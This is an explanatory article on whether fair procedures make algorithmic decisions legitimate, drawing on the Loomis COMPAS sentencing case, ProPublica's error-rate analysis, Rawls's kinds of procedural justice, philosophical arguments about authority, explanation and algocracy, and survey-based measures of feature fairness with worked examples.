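# Process fairness: whether a fair procedure makes an algorithmic decision legitimate

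## What a fair process is, and what legitimacy means

Process fairness is the fairness of how people make a decision, as distinct from what they decide. Courts, banks and welfare offices now use algorithms to help decide who goes to prison, who gets a loan and who receives a benefit. *The Fairness Field Guide* (2022) notes that most of the fairness measures computer scientists have proposed for these systems concern outcome fairness, the fairness of the results. One measure compares how often a system makes mistakes about Black people and about white people. Process fairness covers who authorised the system, what information it uses, whether outsiders can see how it works, whether everyone faces the same rule, and whether the decision subject (the person whose case it is) can contest the decision. Some philosophers, lawyers and computer scientists hold that a fair process can make a decision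 legitimate even when the result is bad, while others hold that a process is only as good as its results.

### One defendant, five questions

Eric Loomis pleaded guilty in La Crosse County, Wisconsin, to attempting to flee a traffic officer and to driving a car without its owner's consent. Prosecutors believed he had also been the driver in a drive-by shooting, which he denied. His sentencing report included a risk score from COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions), a commercial tool from Northpointe. He scored as high risk on all three scales, for pretrial, general and violent recidivism. The judge ruled out probation, citing the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history on supervision and the risk score, and imposed consecutive sentences that included a total of six years of confinement. Loomis argued that the use of the score violated his right to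 due process. The state's supreme court rejected that argument in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), in an opinion by Justice Ann Walsh Bradley.

The Wisconsin Department of Corrections chose COMPAS in 2012 for its own officers, but the judge used it in sentencing, which the department had not approved. The report the judge was reading included the department's instruction that risk scores were not meant to determine how severe a sentence should be or whether someone goes to prison. The tool's developer did not design it for sentencing either, according to the Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOW upholds use of COMPAS at sentencing* (2016). Kentucky's legislature, by contrast, had ordered sentencing judges to consider such assessments. The Wisconsin court permitted the practice after the fact, on condition that the score never be the determinative factor in deciding whether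 someone can live safely under supervision.

Features are the pieces of information that go into the score. Northpointe's guide describes them as mostly criminal history, with limited use of factors such as criminal associates and substance abuse. The report on Loomis listed 21 questions with his answers, which showed twelve earlier arrests. The full questionnaire has 137 questions, and Northpointe told the investigative news organisation ProPublica that its formula includes education and whether a defendant has a job. A person might object to some of these features however well they predict, since nobody chooses the family or the schools they grow up with.

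Northpointe treats the formula as a trade secret, so the rule was not open. Neither Loomis nor the judge knew how much each answer counted. David Thompson, an expert witness for the defence, testified that the judge could not tell whether the tool was comparing Loomis with people from Wisconsin, New York or California.

It is hard to say whether the rule applies equally to everyone. Lawyers and computer scientists use "procedural regularity" to mean applying the same rule, fixed in advance, to everyone. A program with fixed weights mostly meets this standard, because it gives the same score to the same answers. But some of the answers come from an interview, and researchers reporting to California's prison department in 2007 found no sound evidence that different evaluators would rate the same person consistently. A 2010 study for the same department concluded that the tool was reliable.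 Regularity also has drawbacks. Naudts and Vedder (2025), in *Fairness and Artificial Intelligence*, imagine a system that fines every speeding driver the same amount. Politicians get no special treatment, but someone rushing to see a sick relative in hospital is fined like everyone else.

Loomis could partly contest the score. He could correct the listed answers and offer other evidence that the score was too high. He could not argue that the formula gave an old arrest too much weight, because he could not see the weights. The court held that the opportunity he had was enough.

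A system can do well on some of these questions and badly on others. A county could publish its full formula and still include a defendant's family background in it. Even good answers to all five would not establish whether Loomis was likely to commit another crime.

Computer scientists often use "procedural fairness" for something narrower than this. Nina Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, for example, use "process fairness" for the acceptability of a model's features. "Input fairness" is a better name for this, since it leaves out authorisation, openness and contestation. *The Fairness Field Guide* reports Alice Xiang and Inioluwa Deborah Raji's objection that the usage in machine learning misses what lawyers mean by "procedural fairness". They think an assessment should cover the system surrounding an algorithm and how people use it, as well as the algorithm's specification.

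### Rawls's three kinds of procedural justice

Much of this argument uses the philosopher John Rawls's vocabulary. In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls (1999) sorts procedures by whether a standard for the right result exists apart from the procedure, and by whether the procedure is sure to meet that standard.

Rawls uses cutting a cake as his example of perfect procedural justice. Two people want to share a cake equally, so one cuts and the other chooses. The cutter will cut equally, because the other person would take any larger piece. The standard of equal shares is set before the procedure, and the procedure guarantees it, provided the cutter can cut evenly and wants as much cake as possible. Rawls thought perfect procedural justice rare, if not impossible, in cases of much practical interest.

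A criminal trial is imperfect procedural justice. The right result is to convict the defendant if and only if he committed the offence, but no set of rules can guarantee it. Everyone involved may follow the law carefully and an innocent person may still go to prison. Rawls says that such a miscarriage of justice comes from "no human fault" but from an unlucky combination of circumstances.

Pure procedural justice has no independent standard for a fair outcome. Rawls's example is a series of fair bets that people enter freely, with no cheating and an expected gain of zero. (Winning or losing ten dollars on a fair coin has an expected gain of ½ × 10 − ½ × 10 = 0.) Whoever holds the money at the end holds it fairly, or at least not unfairly, because of how it got there. Rawls adds a condition that matters for automated systems, which is that the players must actually carry out the procedure.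 Nobody may take ten dollars from a stranger on the grounds that she could have lost it in a fair bet. By the same reasoning, where pure procedural justice is the model, an agency could not defend a refusal by showing that a fair procedure might have produced it.

Much of the dispute over algorithmic decisions is about whether they are more like a trial or a fair bet. If they are like a trial, the right answer doesn't depend on the procedure, since the defendant will or will not be arrested again, and the borrower will or will not repay, however the decision was made. Even an impeccable process can then get a person wrong, so it seems natural to judge the process by how often it makes mistakes and about whom. *Measuring the right thing* (2025), a paper on the assessment of AI systems, explains that if all we need to know about a procedure is the kind of outcomes it produces, a separate measure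 of procedural justice is superfluous. If the decisions are like a fair bet, the result is fair once officials have properly followed a fair procedure, and there is nothing else to check.

Researchers disagree about how to classify algorithmic decisions. Tang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Procedural Fairness Through Decoupling Objectionable Data Generating Components*, follow pure procedural justice. They treat automated decision-making as a small social institution and apply their requirements to the process that generates the data, not to the predictions. This goes well beyond Rawls, who applied the idea to society's constitution and main economic and social arrangements, and held that a just procedure exists only against a just background. A risk score looks more like evidence at a trial, because later events can prove it wrong. A prison sentence is harder to classify. Bradley points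 out that sentencing has several purposes, only some of which concern reoffending. It is also hard to name a fact that would show that six years is correct and five is a mistake. The Loomis case may therefore involve both a prediction that has a right answer and a sentencing judgement that does not.

Even when a decision is classed with trials, the value of its procedure remains open to dispute. Alexis Morin-Martel, in the Blog of the APA's *Why Care About Fair Legal Procedures?*, describes a disagreement between two legal philosophers. Ronald Dworkin values good procedures because they reduce the risk of convicting the innocent. Denise Meyerson replies that convicting someone unheard would be wrong even when the evidence is so clear that nothing they said could change the verdict. Dworkin's side can answer that officials are bad at recognising such cases, so always hearing the defendant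 prevents more errors in the long run. Both positions support the same conduct in nearly every courtroom, but for different reasons.

### Legitimacy, in fact and in people's minds

"Legitimate" has two meanings that are easy to confuse. A decision-maker has normative legitimacy if it is in fact entitled to decide, and perceived legitimacy if people believe it is. Surveys and experiments measure perceived legitimacy. That idea goes back to the sociologist Max Weber. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010), Weber held that a regime is legitimate when those who live under it have a certain faith in it.

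People can be wrong about whether a decision is legitimate. Morin-Martel gives the example of a belief, common in some far-right groups in the United States, that prosecutors and judges treated the rioters of January 6, 2021 more harshly than people arrested in the demonstrations after George Floyd's death. Those groups saw the prosecutions as illegitimate, but an analysis of court records found no such disparity. Trust can also be misplaced. Over some twenty years, British courts convicted hundreds of postmasters of theft or fraud based on figures from flawed accounting software. Those figures did not justify the convictions, however much the courts trusted them.

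People's beliefs about whether a process is fair are still some evidence of whether it is. Morin-Martel argues that when members of a marginalised group share a belief that courts treat them unfairly, the burden of proof falls on anyone who says they are wrong. Even so, the belief is only a reason to investigate, and the investigation may confirm or refute it.

Legitimacy also differs from fairness and justice. A judge who has the right to sentence someone may still give an unfair sentence. On Rawls's account, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises it, legitimacy is a weaker requirement than justice, so an institution can be legitimate but unjust. Philip Pettit separates the two further, arguing that a state is illegitimate if it imposes even a just social order in an improper way.

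Accuracy does not give anyone the right to decide. A neighbour who could reliably predict who will commit a crime would still have no authority to lock anyone up. *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, a chapter of the textbook on fairness and machine learning by Solon Barocas, Moritz Hardt and Arvind Narayanan, makes this point using facial analysis. If people fear that a government will use the technology to oppress them, equalising its error rates between racial groups does not address that fear. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan conclude that the question of whether to use a system at all comes before the question of how it treats different groups.

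### How a predictive model learns, and how it errs

Some automated systems apply rules that officials wrote by hand, but a predictive model's rule comes from training on past cases. Suppose a county has files on 10,000 past defendants. Each file contains features, such as age and number of prior offences, and a label, the recorded outcome that the model should learn to predict, such as whether police arrested the person again within two years. Training repeatedly adjusts the weight given to each feature to reduce the mismatch between the model's predictions and the labels. Developers then test the model on files they kept out of training, since a model can do well on familiar cases by memorising them. The model turns a new defendant's features into a score, and somebody has to choose the score at which "high risk" begins.

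The model learns to predict the label, which is not always what officials care about. An arrest, for example, records what police did. Some people commit crimes and are never arrested, and police arrest others who did nothing. If such errors are more common for one group than another, the data have label bias, and a model can reproduce that bias while scoring well on every test. Removing a feature may also achieve less than it seems to. Szafran and Bach (2024) observe in *The Human Must Remain the Central Focus* that where neighbourhoods are racially segregated, leaving out ethnicity does little good if location stays in. Location then serves as a proxy, a permitted feature that carries information about an excluded one.

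Accuracy is the share of all predictions that match the label. It hides the difference between two kinds of mistake. A false positive is a person whom the model marks as high risk and whom police do not arrest again, and a false negative is a person marked as low risk whom they do. The rates are

- false positive rate = false positives ÷ everyone not rearrested
- false negative rate = false negatives ÷ everyone rearrested

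A false positive may keep a defendant awaiting trial in jail for months for no reason, while the harm from a false negative falls mostly on other people.

COMPAS became the standard example of these errors in 2016, when ProPublica published an analysis of its scores in Broward County, Florida. The sheriff's office there used the scores mainly to decide whom to release before trial, a different purpose from the one in the Loomis case. According to ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, the journalists used a public records request to obtain the scores of all 18,610 people whom the county had assessed in 2013 and 2014, and kept the 11,757 assessed before trial. They matched these people to court records by name and date of birth, and this produced errors in about 4 per cent of a sample they checked. They defined recidivism as a new arrest within two years, excluding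 traffic tickets and some minor violations. COMPAS scores run from 1 to 10, and ProPublica counted scores of 5 or more, the tool's "medium" and "high" bands, as higher risk.

For the 7,214 defendants with enough follow-up, the results were these:

| | Low score, not rearrested | Higher score, not rearrested | Low score, rearrested | Higher score, rearrested | False positive rate | False negative rate |
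|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All defendants | 2,681 | 1,282 | 1,216 | 2,035 | 32% | 37% |
| Black defendants | 990 | 805 | 532 | 1,369 | 45% | 28% |
| White defendants | 1,139 | 349 | 461 | 505 | 23% | 48% |

Overall accuracy is (2,681 + 2,035) ÷ 7,214, or about 65 per cent. (ProPublica's figure of 61 per cent for correct predictions is the share of higher-scoring defendants whom police rearrested.) Accuracy was fairly close for the two groups, at 64 per cent for Black defendants and 67 per cent for white defendants. But among people who were not rearrested, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have received a higher score, while among people who were rearrested, white defendants were more likely to have received a lower one. Northpointe disputed the analysis. A higher score did mean roughly the same thing for both groups, since police rearrested 63 per cent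 of the Black defendants who received one and 59 per cent of the white defendants. Researchers have since used the dataset to test measures of outcome fairness and to ask which features a model should use.

### Four views

There are four competing views of what would make a decision like the one about Loomis legitimate. Defenders of open and authorised procedures require that the decision-maker have authority to use the system, and that members of the community be able to tell whether it is using its power legitimately, which is called the publicity requirement. Those who focus on inputs ask which facts about a person a model may fairly use, regardless of its error rates. Those who focus on public trust draw on the psychologist Tom Tyler's research to argue that people come to regard institutions as entitled to decide when those institutions treat them fairly, even if the decision goes against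 them. Those who focus on results believe that a process gains legitimacy from its outcomes and loses it when they are bad.

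## The case for open and authorised procedures

Eric Loomis could object to his risk score even if it was right, because the formula was secret and no legislature had told Wisconsin's judges to use it. Several philosophers have tried to explain why such objections should count. Some of their arguments are based on what officials owe the public, and others on what officials owe the person whose case they are deciding.

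### Power that people can check

In *Legitimacy, Authority, and the Political Value of Explanations*, Lazar (2022) says that one person has power over another if she can shape the other's options, prospects or beliefs and the other cannot do the same to her. Algorithms can give a few people a lot of this power. Before risk scores, nobody could influence bail decisions across many American jurisdictions without going through legislatures or courts. The head of Northpointe can now do so by telling the company's engineers to build one understanding of fairness into its risk scores instead of another.

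Lazar sets three standards for power of this kind. First, it must serve justified ends. Second, the people who hold it must use it in the right way, which he calls procedural legitimacy. They must stay within set limits, apply rules that everyone can learn in advance, treat like cases alike, let people see and answer the evidence against them, and face removal if they fail to do so. Third, they must have what he calls proper authority, which means that the community has authorised them, usually by democratic means.

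Lazar argues that good ends are not enough, because power over others threatens their freedom and places some people above the rest even when the powerful use it well. Rules and elections restore some equality by giving people some control over the officials who control them. A dictator's subjects have no such control, and Lazar thinks they have good reason to overthrow even a wise and benign dictator.

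He derives the publicity requirement from this. The argument runs roughly as follows.

1. People hold power legitimately and with authority only if they keep to limits that the community has set and the community can hold them to account.
2. A community cannot enforce limits, or knowingly authorise what officials do, if it has no way of finding out what they do.
3. So members of the community must be able to tell whether officials are using their power legitimately and with authority.
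4. When officials rely on an algorithm, people can tell this only if the officials can explain how the system reaches its decisions.
5. So officials who cannot explain their systems fall short of legitimacy and authority.

Lazar illustrates the need for openness with a story about litter. A town appoints 1,000 special constables to penalise people for littering. A computer picks them at random, notifies them privately and keeps no record. The next day one of them orders you to pick up some rubbish that isn't yours. A real constable's order would give you some reason to obey, but neither you nor anyone else in the street can tell this one from a bossy stranger. Lazar concludes that the town has failed to give its constables authority.

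The point about accountability is hard to deny, because nobody can appeal against a breach of the rules, or vote out the official responsible, if the breach is invisible. Lazar's stronger claim, that publicity is part of what legitimacy is, is more doubtful. It relies on the idea that people who cannot tell whether officials are treating them as equals do not have equal standing. Yet a clerk who handles an application impeccably behind a closed door does seem to treat the applicant as an equal, even if she never finds out. Lazar's answer is that social relations consist partly in how the people in them understand them. His practical conclusion does not depend on the stronger claim, though, because a clerk whom nobody can check is unaccountable however well he behaves.

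On this view, officials owe explanations mainly to the political community and secondarily to the decision subject, so they need not explain every decision as long as they could if asked. The explanation need only be clear enough for a reasonably competent citizen to follow. Where openness would help people game a system, officials may instead explain the system in confidence to elected representatives. Northpointe might therefore have met Lazar's standard by showing its formula to a committee of the Wisconsin legislature in closed session, even though Loomis would still not have seen it.

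Lazar wants explanations to go beyond a model's calculations and cover which rule the system applies, what data it learned from, whether a trivial change in the inputs would have reversed a decision, and whether engineers chose arbitrarily between models that performed equally well overall but would have decided some people's cases differently. He also wants an audit trail from each decision to someone with the authority to make it.

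Australia's Robodebt scheme shows why it matters to know which rule a system applies. The system sent debt notices to thousands of people who had supposedly been overpaid benefits. It assumed that people earn their yearly income in equal fortnightly amounts. If a fruit picker earned 26,000 dollars in half a year and nothing in the other half, the system would treat her as earning 1,000 dollars every fortnight, including the thirteen in which she earned nothing and rightly claimed benefits. The system did well on procedural regularity because it applied the same rule to everyone. But Lazar says it had no right to apply that rule, as a class action against the government revealed.

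The argument applies to some private companies more clearly than to others. Lazar distinguishes governments, which act in the community's name, from ordinary businesses, which act with its permission. Between them are companies that govern on the community's behalf, such as the online platforms that enforce copyright law. Governments protect these platforms from liability for pirated material if they block it promptly, so the platforms block too much and in effect rewrite the law without anyone's authorisation. Lazar holds such companies to much the same standards as governments. An ordinary business must be able to show that it has permission to operate, but the procedural standards may not apply to it. The publicity requirement could therefore be much weaker for a bank that refuses a loan than for a court.

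This does not mean that a good procedure excuses a bad result, because Lazar's three standards apply together. He accepts that a sufficiently important end can occasionally justify acting without authority, and he treats legitimacy as a matter of degree.

### Competence and entitlement

*Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* (Stone and Mittelstadt, 2024) separates the question of who may decide from the questions of how they should decide and for what purpose. In its example, you have an excellent record as an investor, and you care about a friend who spends on impulse and likes risky investments. Even if you would manage her savings carefully and fairly, you are not entitled to take over her finances. The paper uses "legitimacy" only for the question of who may decide, so the term corresponds to what Lazar calls authority.

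Stone and Mittelstadt argue that a decision-maker could be accurate, fair, efficient and expert without being entitled to decide, so something else must create the entitlement. It follows that the people who build and run a county's bail algorithm might have no right to influence who goes to jail, even if its code is published, it makes few mistakes and its error rates are equal for every group. Stone and Mittelstadt criticise several writers on automated decisions, including Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, for tying legitimacy to such qualities. They worry that a firm could make its system fairer and more accurate and then claim power that nobody gave it.

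The friend already has the right to manage her own money, and nobody else needs to manage it for her. But a defendant cannot set his own bail, so somebody must have power over him, and competence may matter in deciding who that should be. Some philosophers, including Joseph Raz and Richard Arneson, hold that power is legitimate when it achieves the right ends at least as well as any feasible alternative. Even so, competence doesn't explain why Magistrate Smith may set bail and Joe, an equally able member of the public, may not. The difference is that Smith was appointed under a law.

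Using illegitimate power can sometimes be permissible. Stone and Mittelstadt give the example of apartheid South Africa, which had no right to rule but had an overriding reason to enforce its law against murder. Some algorithms also need no new approval. An insurer with legal permission to set premiums, for example, may already have the authority it needs. Stone and Mittelstadt are concerned with new relations of power, such as the influence over detention that Northpointe acquired from the state. They consider three ways a company or agency might gain the right to such power.

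Consent makes many decisions in private life legitimate. But it has to be informed and voluntary, and consent to automated decisions is often neither. People may not know that a system is in use, and many could not understand it if they did. They also cannot easily refuse. A defendant has only one court to go to, a borrower may find that every lender uses automated scoring, and the nearest school without algorithmic admissions may be too far away. Poor people tend to have the fewest alternatives, so they are the most likely to face a system they have not validly consented to. Stone and Mittelstadt conclude that consent can at best legitimate low-stakes systems.

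Rawls's idea of public reason requires officials to justify power with reasons that no reasonable citizen would reject, whatever her religion or philosophy. It does not require anyone's actual agreement. But Rawls meant it for the essentials of a constitution, such as equal political rights and the rule of law, and it does not settle questions of detail. The designer of a risk score has to decide how many people who would not reoffend may go to jail to prevent one crime by a released defendant. The principle that citizens are equal does not determine that number, and reasonable people will differ over what prison does to work, family and mental health, and over how much weight public safety deserves. Stone and Mittelstadt allow exceptions for systems so important that they belong to the basic structure of society, and for groups, such as some professions, whose members already share enough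 beliefs to settle these questions.

They have more hope for democratic authorisation, which can settle a question even when people never agree on the answer. Power is objectionable, on this view, because it lets some people make decisions for others, and democracy answers the objection by giving everyone equal influence over collective decisions. Parliaments and regulators could license decision systems without citizens voting on the code. They already authorise insurers this way, setting capital requirements and forbidding discrimination but leaving the insurers to calculate premiums within those limits. By this test Kentucky's judges, whose legislature ordered them to consider risk assessments, had a stronger claim to legitimacy than the judge who sentenced Loomis, even if the scores were equally good.

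Democratic authorisation also has limits. Stone and Mittelstadt admit that it does not guarantee any particular outcome, and a majority can authorise an unfair system. They expect authorisation to confer only some legitimacy, because wealth brings extra influence in every real democracy. It also does little for visa applicants, who have no vote in the country deciding their case. The division of labour between parliaments and experts is also less clear than the insurance example suggests. If choosing a cut-off score means weighing jail for some people against crimes by others, a legislature that leaves "technical" decisions to engineers gives them some of the power it was supposed to control.

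### What officials owe the person

A legislature could authorise a risk score and inspect the formula in private, yet leave the defendant not knowing how to respond to the score in court. Vredenburgh (2021), in *The Right to Explanation*, argues that the defendant also has a claim to an explanation. The argument uses a test for rights from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon. A constraint on decision-makers amounts to a right if it protects a weighty and widespread interest from a real threat, protects it better than the alternatives would, and imposes a tolerable burden.

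Vredenburgh calls this interest informed self-advocacy. It includes having a say in what the rules are, being able to plan one's conduct around them, and being able to get mistakes and unfairness corrected. Josef K., in Kafka's *The Trial*, can do none of these things. He never learns the charge or the rules, so he could not have set out to obey the law and cannot defend himself. Vredenburgh sees a similar problem in Washington, D.C., which in 2009 introduced a complex proprietary model to help decide which teachers to fire. Teachers could not find anyone to explain the dismissals. Sarah Bax, a mathematics teacher, asked how the city could justify judging people by a measure it could not explain.

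Vredenburgh confines the right to hierarchies, public or private, that people cannot realistically avoid. The people at the bottom of these hierarchies are subject to the authority of others and cannot see all the rules.

The information a person should receive depends on what she needs to do with it. To comment on a proposed rule or challenge a decision, she needs to know the rule and the main reasons for it. To plan, she needs to know what generally brings about the result that the rule rewards, such as what makes borrowers more likely to repay. Evidence of a problem may not be enough on its own. Kyle Behm, who had bipolar disorder, applied for several low-skilled jobs in 2012 and 2013. All of them involved personality tests, and every employer rejected him. A friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest score. His father, a retired lawyer, filed a discrimination complaint based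 on this information, but most people who learned only that they had scored red would not know what the employers thought the test measured, or whether it measured that well.

Requiring explanations could be impractical. A simple explanation may omit what matters, a detailed one may baffle everyone but experts, and a separate one for each person would be very expensive. Vredenburgh proposes describing the rules in general terms and providing free experts to help people use them. That would have worked for Robodebt, because its averaging rule can be stated in one sentence, and anyone with seasonal work who read it could have spotted the mistake. If a model is too complex to describe, engineers can train a simpler one to imitate it and describe that instead, but this helps only if the simpler model imitates the original accurately.

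Other philosophers doubt that there is such a right. Karlan and Kugelberg (2025), in *No right to an explanation*, argue that a general right is often unnecessary, unfeasible or poorly targeted, although explanations sometimes serve important purposes. *Explanation and the Right to Explanation* argues that the explanations people want are difficult and perhaps impossible to extract from automated systems, and that evaluating the systems by their outcomes would be better.

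It is also unclear how much Vredenburgh's argument depends on results. Correcting mistakes is a way to get better results, and if audits corrected them more reliably than appeals did, the interest in correction would not require anyone to explain a decision to the person it affected. The interest in planning does not depend on results in the same way, because someone who cannot find out what would qualify her for a loan has lost some control over her life even if all the bank's decisions are correct.

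People may want more than information from a decision-maker. In *What we owe to decision-subjects*, Grant, Behrends and Basl (2023) argue that decision-makers owe people duties of consideration, which govern both what they believe and what they do. A parole board might breach such a duty by believing a prisoner dangerous on grounds it cannot assess, or by ignoring something that ought to count in his favour. Explaining the decision afterwards would not make up for either failure. Grant and colleagues think that using automated systems sometimes violates these duties, and that this is a weighty reason against opaque ones. Meyerson's objection to convicting anyone unheard is similar.

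### From opacity to illegitimacy

One of the best-known arguments that opaque algorithms undermine legitimate government comes from Danaher (2016), in *The Threat of Algocracy*. By "algocracy" Danaher means a system of government in which algorithms organise the information behind decisions and so limit what people within the system can do. Officials may still have the last word. He models the argument on one by the political philosopher David Estlund about "epistocracy", or rule by those who know best:

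1. Some outcomes are better than others whatever procedure produces them, and we should judge the legitimacy of procedures by those outcomes.
2. In every society some people are better than the rest at recognising such outcomes.
3. Giving those people all or most of the power makes procedures more likely to be legitimate.
4. So procedures are more likely to be legitimate when a knowledgeable elite is in charge.

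Estlund presents this as a threat and rejects the conclusion. He thinks that a procedure must be justifiable to the people subject to it, in terms they can understand, and an elite may be unable to give its reasons in such terms. Danaher's idea is that governments may come to prefer algorithms to people because the algorithms get better results, just as they might prefer experts, and run into the same trouble:

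5. A legitimate decision procedure must let people take part in it and understand it.
6. Growing reliance on algorithms leaves people less room to do either.
7. So reliance on algorithms threatens the legitimacy of public decisions.

Danaher argues that people must be able to examine and criticise the factors a tax system uses to pick out likely evaders, though premise 5 does not require everyone to read the code. If the state tells them only what the system does, it fails, on his view, to respect them as moral equals.

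Danaher illustrates premise 6 with Amazon's warehouses. An algorithm assigns each item to whatever shelf has space, so unrelated goods sit side by side, and workers can find things only by following a route the algorithm plots. They know the purpose is efficiency, but they could not run the warehouse without the algorithm. He thinks public agencies could end up in the same position, because trade secrecy protects many systems, machine-learning models generate their own rules, and engineers build each new program on top of many others. A right to human review would not help much, because citizens and courts would need specialists to explain the system to them, and that would bring back rule by experts.

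Danaher holds a mixed view of legitimacy, in which both procedures and results count. He accepts that better tax collection or less biased profiling might be worth some loss of understanding, and he does not go so far as to call algocracy illegitimate.

Chomanski (2022), in *Legitimacy and automated decisions*, argues against premise 5, the requirement of participation and understanding. He proposes a weaker premise, that people's inability to understand or take part in a decision is a reason to think it less legitimate, though other reasons may outweigh it. Even this weaker premise puts pressure on governments. Chomanski imagines a city that must consult the public and holds an open meeting in a place people can reach only by helicopter. An algorithm that anyone could understand after long and expensive training is open to the public in much the same sense. The poor, who are often the targets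 of such systems, can least afford the training.

Chomanski then compares algorithms with the alternative, human judges. In his example, Queen Oona tries criminal cases, and her verdicts depend partly on whether she is hungry, how her polo team is doing and how attractive the defendant is. Her court has a sage who never explains her reasoning. The queen becomes more accurate when she takes the sage's advice, and more accurate still when she defers completely. Chomanski thinks that we should welcome the sage, and that we should accept an opaque algorithm on the same terms. Real judges are opaque too. He cites a review by Jane Goodman-Delahunty and Siegfried Sporer, which found that judges' stated reasons are an unreliable guide to what influences their sentences. In one study, judges mentioned a complex set of factors in their bail decisions, including the defendant's ties to the community,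 but they followed the prosecutor's recommendation. Findings like these also weaken premise 6, since an algorithm takes away little understanding if people already understood little about how judges decide.

Chomanski's reply defeats premise 5 if it is read as a strict condition. Danaher loses little by giving up that condition, because he claimed only that algorithms pose a threat. The story of the queen, Oona, is less convincing. She is already sovereign, and independent auditors have measured how accurate she and the sage are, so the story assumes answers to the disputed questions of who may decide and how anyone knows that the decisions are good. Lazar also has an answer to the point about judges' hidden motives. Even if those motives stay hidden, a court can show what procedure it followed, what evidence it used and who had the authority to decide.

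Volkov (2025) replies in *The root of algocratic illegitimacy* by questioning the link between opacity and illegitimacy on which premise 5 depends. Volkov argues that opacity makes government illegitimate only because it leads to further wrongs, in which rulers fail in their obligations to the public or violate its rights. A minister who conceals her reasons, for instance, may be escaping a duty to answer for them. But an algorithm does not seem to have duties as a minister does, so standards made for human rulers apply to it with less force. Volkov concludes that critics of algocracy need new grounds for calling it illegitimate.

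This is a serious objection to condemning a government run by an algorithm solely because it is opaque. It is a much weaker defence of existing governments, where judges read the risk scores, departments buy the software and ministers answer for the debt notices. All of them have duties that they can breach by relying on something they cannot explain. The objection also doesn't answer Stone and Mittelstadt's argument, which would apply even to a perfectly transparent machine, because someone would still have to say who gave it its power.

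### A case where accuracy may be enough

Medicine is the hardest case for defenders of open procedures. Most patients would prefer a treatment that works better for reasons nobody understands to a well-understood treatment that works less well. Lazar accepts this and attributes it to three features of medicine. Researchers can test treatments in randomised trials, patients have good reason to trust their doctors, and both want the patient to get better. Those features are often missing when officials use algorithms to predict what people will do.

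IDx-DR, the first medical AI device that the US Food and Drug Administration approved for marketing, detects diabetic retinopathy, a complication of diabetes that can cause blindness. A practitioner uploads pictures of the patient's retinas, and within minutes the device recommends either a referral to an eye specialist or another screening in twelve months. Proceduralists about legitimacy hold that a decision is legitimate if an appropriate procedure produced it, even when the decision is wrong. This view leaves open what makes a procedure appropriate. For referrals, plausibly only results matter, because the aim is to give scarce appointments to the patients who need them, and explaining how the device reads an image may not help with that.

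People who agree on this can still disagree about which results are right. Suppose that the device is correct for 90 patients in every 100, and that 20 of the 100 belong to a minority. If all ten mistakes affect minority patients, the minority could reasonably ask why it should accept the procedure. Dividing the mistakes equally between the two groups would not settle the matter, because the error rate would be 25 per cent for the minority and about 6 per cent for the majority. Clinics could use a lower threshold for referring the minority, but then they would refer one patient and turn away another with the same score. They might tell the second patient that the decision was not really about him, since their job is to share out appointments across a whole population.

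That answer is hard to reconcile with a duty to consider each person's case, though it may be tolerable when the patient will have another screening in a year. A specialist's examination can show whether someone has retinopathy, but not how a clinic should divide its mistakes between groups or how much accuracy it should give up to divide them more evenly. Somebody has to make those choices, and the accuracy of the device does not determine who that should be.

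## The case for judging the inputs

Even if a legislature authorised a risk score and a court published the formula, the score might still count a mother's arrest against her son. The COMPAS questionnaire asks defendants whether either of their parents was ever arrested, how often they have trouble paying bills and what grades they got in high school. Some of the answers may help to predict crime, but many people would object to a judge using them even if the score were accurate and made mistakes equally often about every group.

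Grgić-Hlača, Zafar and colleagues proposed a way to measure objections of this kind in *The Case for Process Fairness in Learning* (2016). They asked people which features a model could fairly use, and defined the model's process fairness as the share of people who think all its features are fair to use. Despite its name, this measures only the fairness of the inputs. They developed the idea in *Beyond Distributive Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making* (2018).

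Grgić-Hlača and colleagues asked the public because a dataset leaves out much of what makes a feature fair or unfair. It may matter whether the person chose the feature, how reliably anyone can establish it, whether using it invades the person's privacy, and whether it is causally connected to the outcome. A file on 10,000 defendants may show that police rearrest young people more often, but it does not show that nobody chooses their age. People know this without any data. They are much worse at guessing how a feature will change a model's predictions, so the researchers work out those effects from the data and ask people only how they would judge a feature if it had a given effect.

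### Three ways to count objections

Let N be the number of people in the survey. For each feature f, let U(f) be the people who think it fair to use when they know nothing about its effects. Let A(f) be the people who think it fair if it makes the predictions more accurate, and D(f) the people who think it fair even if it increases the disparity between groups. For a model with a set of features F, the three measures are

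- feature-apriori fairness = |⋂ U(f)| ÷ N
- feature-accuracy fairness = |⋂ X(f)| ÷ N, where X(f) is A(f) if the feature raises accuracy and U(f) if it does not
- feature-disparity fairness = |⋂ Y(f)| ÷ N, where Y(f) is D(f) if the feature raises disparity and U(f) if it does not

The symbol ⋂ denotes the set of people who belong to the group for every feature in F, and the bars denote the size of that set. Each measure runs from 0 to 1, and unfairness is 1 minus fairness.

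In a hypothetical survey of ten people, respondents 1 to 9 approve of using prior offences, respondents 1 to 8 approve of using the current charge, and only respondents 1, 2, 3 and 9 approve of using age. A model that uses prior offences alone has a feature-apriori fairness of 0.9. Adding the charge loses respondent 9 and lowers the score to 0.8. Adding age loses respondents 4 to 8 and lowers it to 0.3. Respondent 9 approves of using age but still isn't counted, because she objects to using the charge.

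Now suppose that age makes the predictions more accurate, and that respondents 4, 5 and 6 would accept it for that reason. If nobody changes their mind about the other two features, feature-accuracy fairness is 0.6. If age also widens the gap between the error rates for Black and white defendants, and respondent 3 would reject it for that reason, feature-disparity fairness is 0.2. Neither figure shows what people think of a feature that both improves accuracy and widens the gap, because no survey question covers the two effects together.

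### Choosing features quickly

Age costs more or less depending on when developers add it. In an empty model it costs 0.6, because six of the ten respondents object to it. After prior offences and the charge it costs only 0.5, because one of those six, respondent 10, already objected to the other features and nobody can lose his approval twice. A function with this pattern of shrinking increases is called submodular. In symbols, if every feature in S is also in T, and f is in neither, then

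unfairness(S + f) − unfairness(S) ≥ unfairness(T + f) − unfairness(T)

Adding f raises unfairness by the share of people who approve of everything already included but object to f. Anyone who approves of everything in T also approves of everything in S, so adding f to T can't raise unfairness more than adding it to S.

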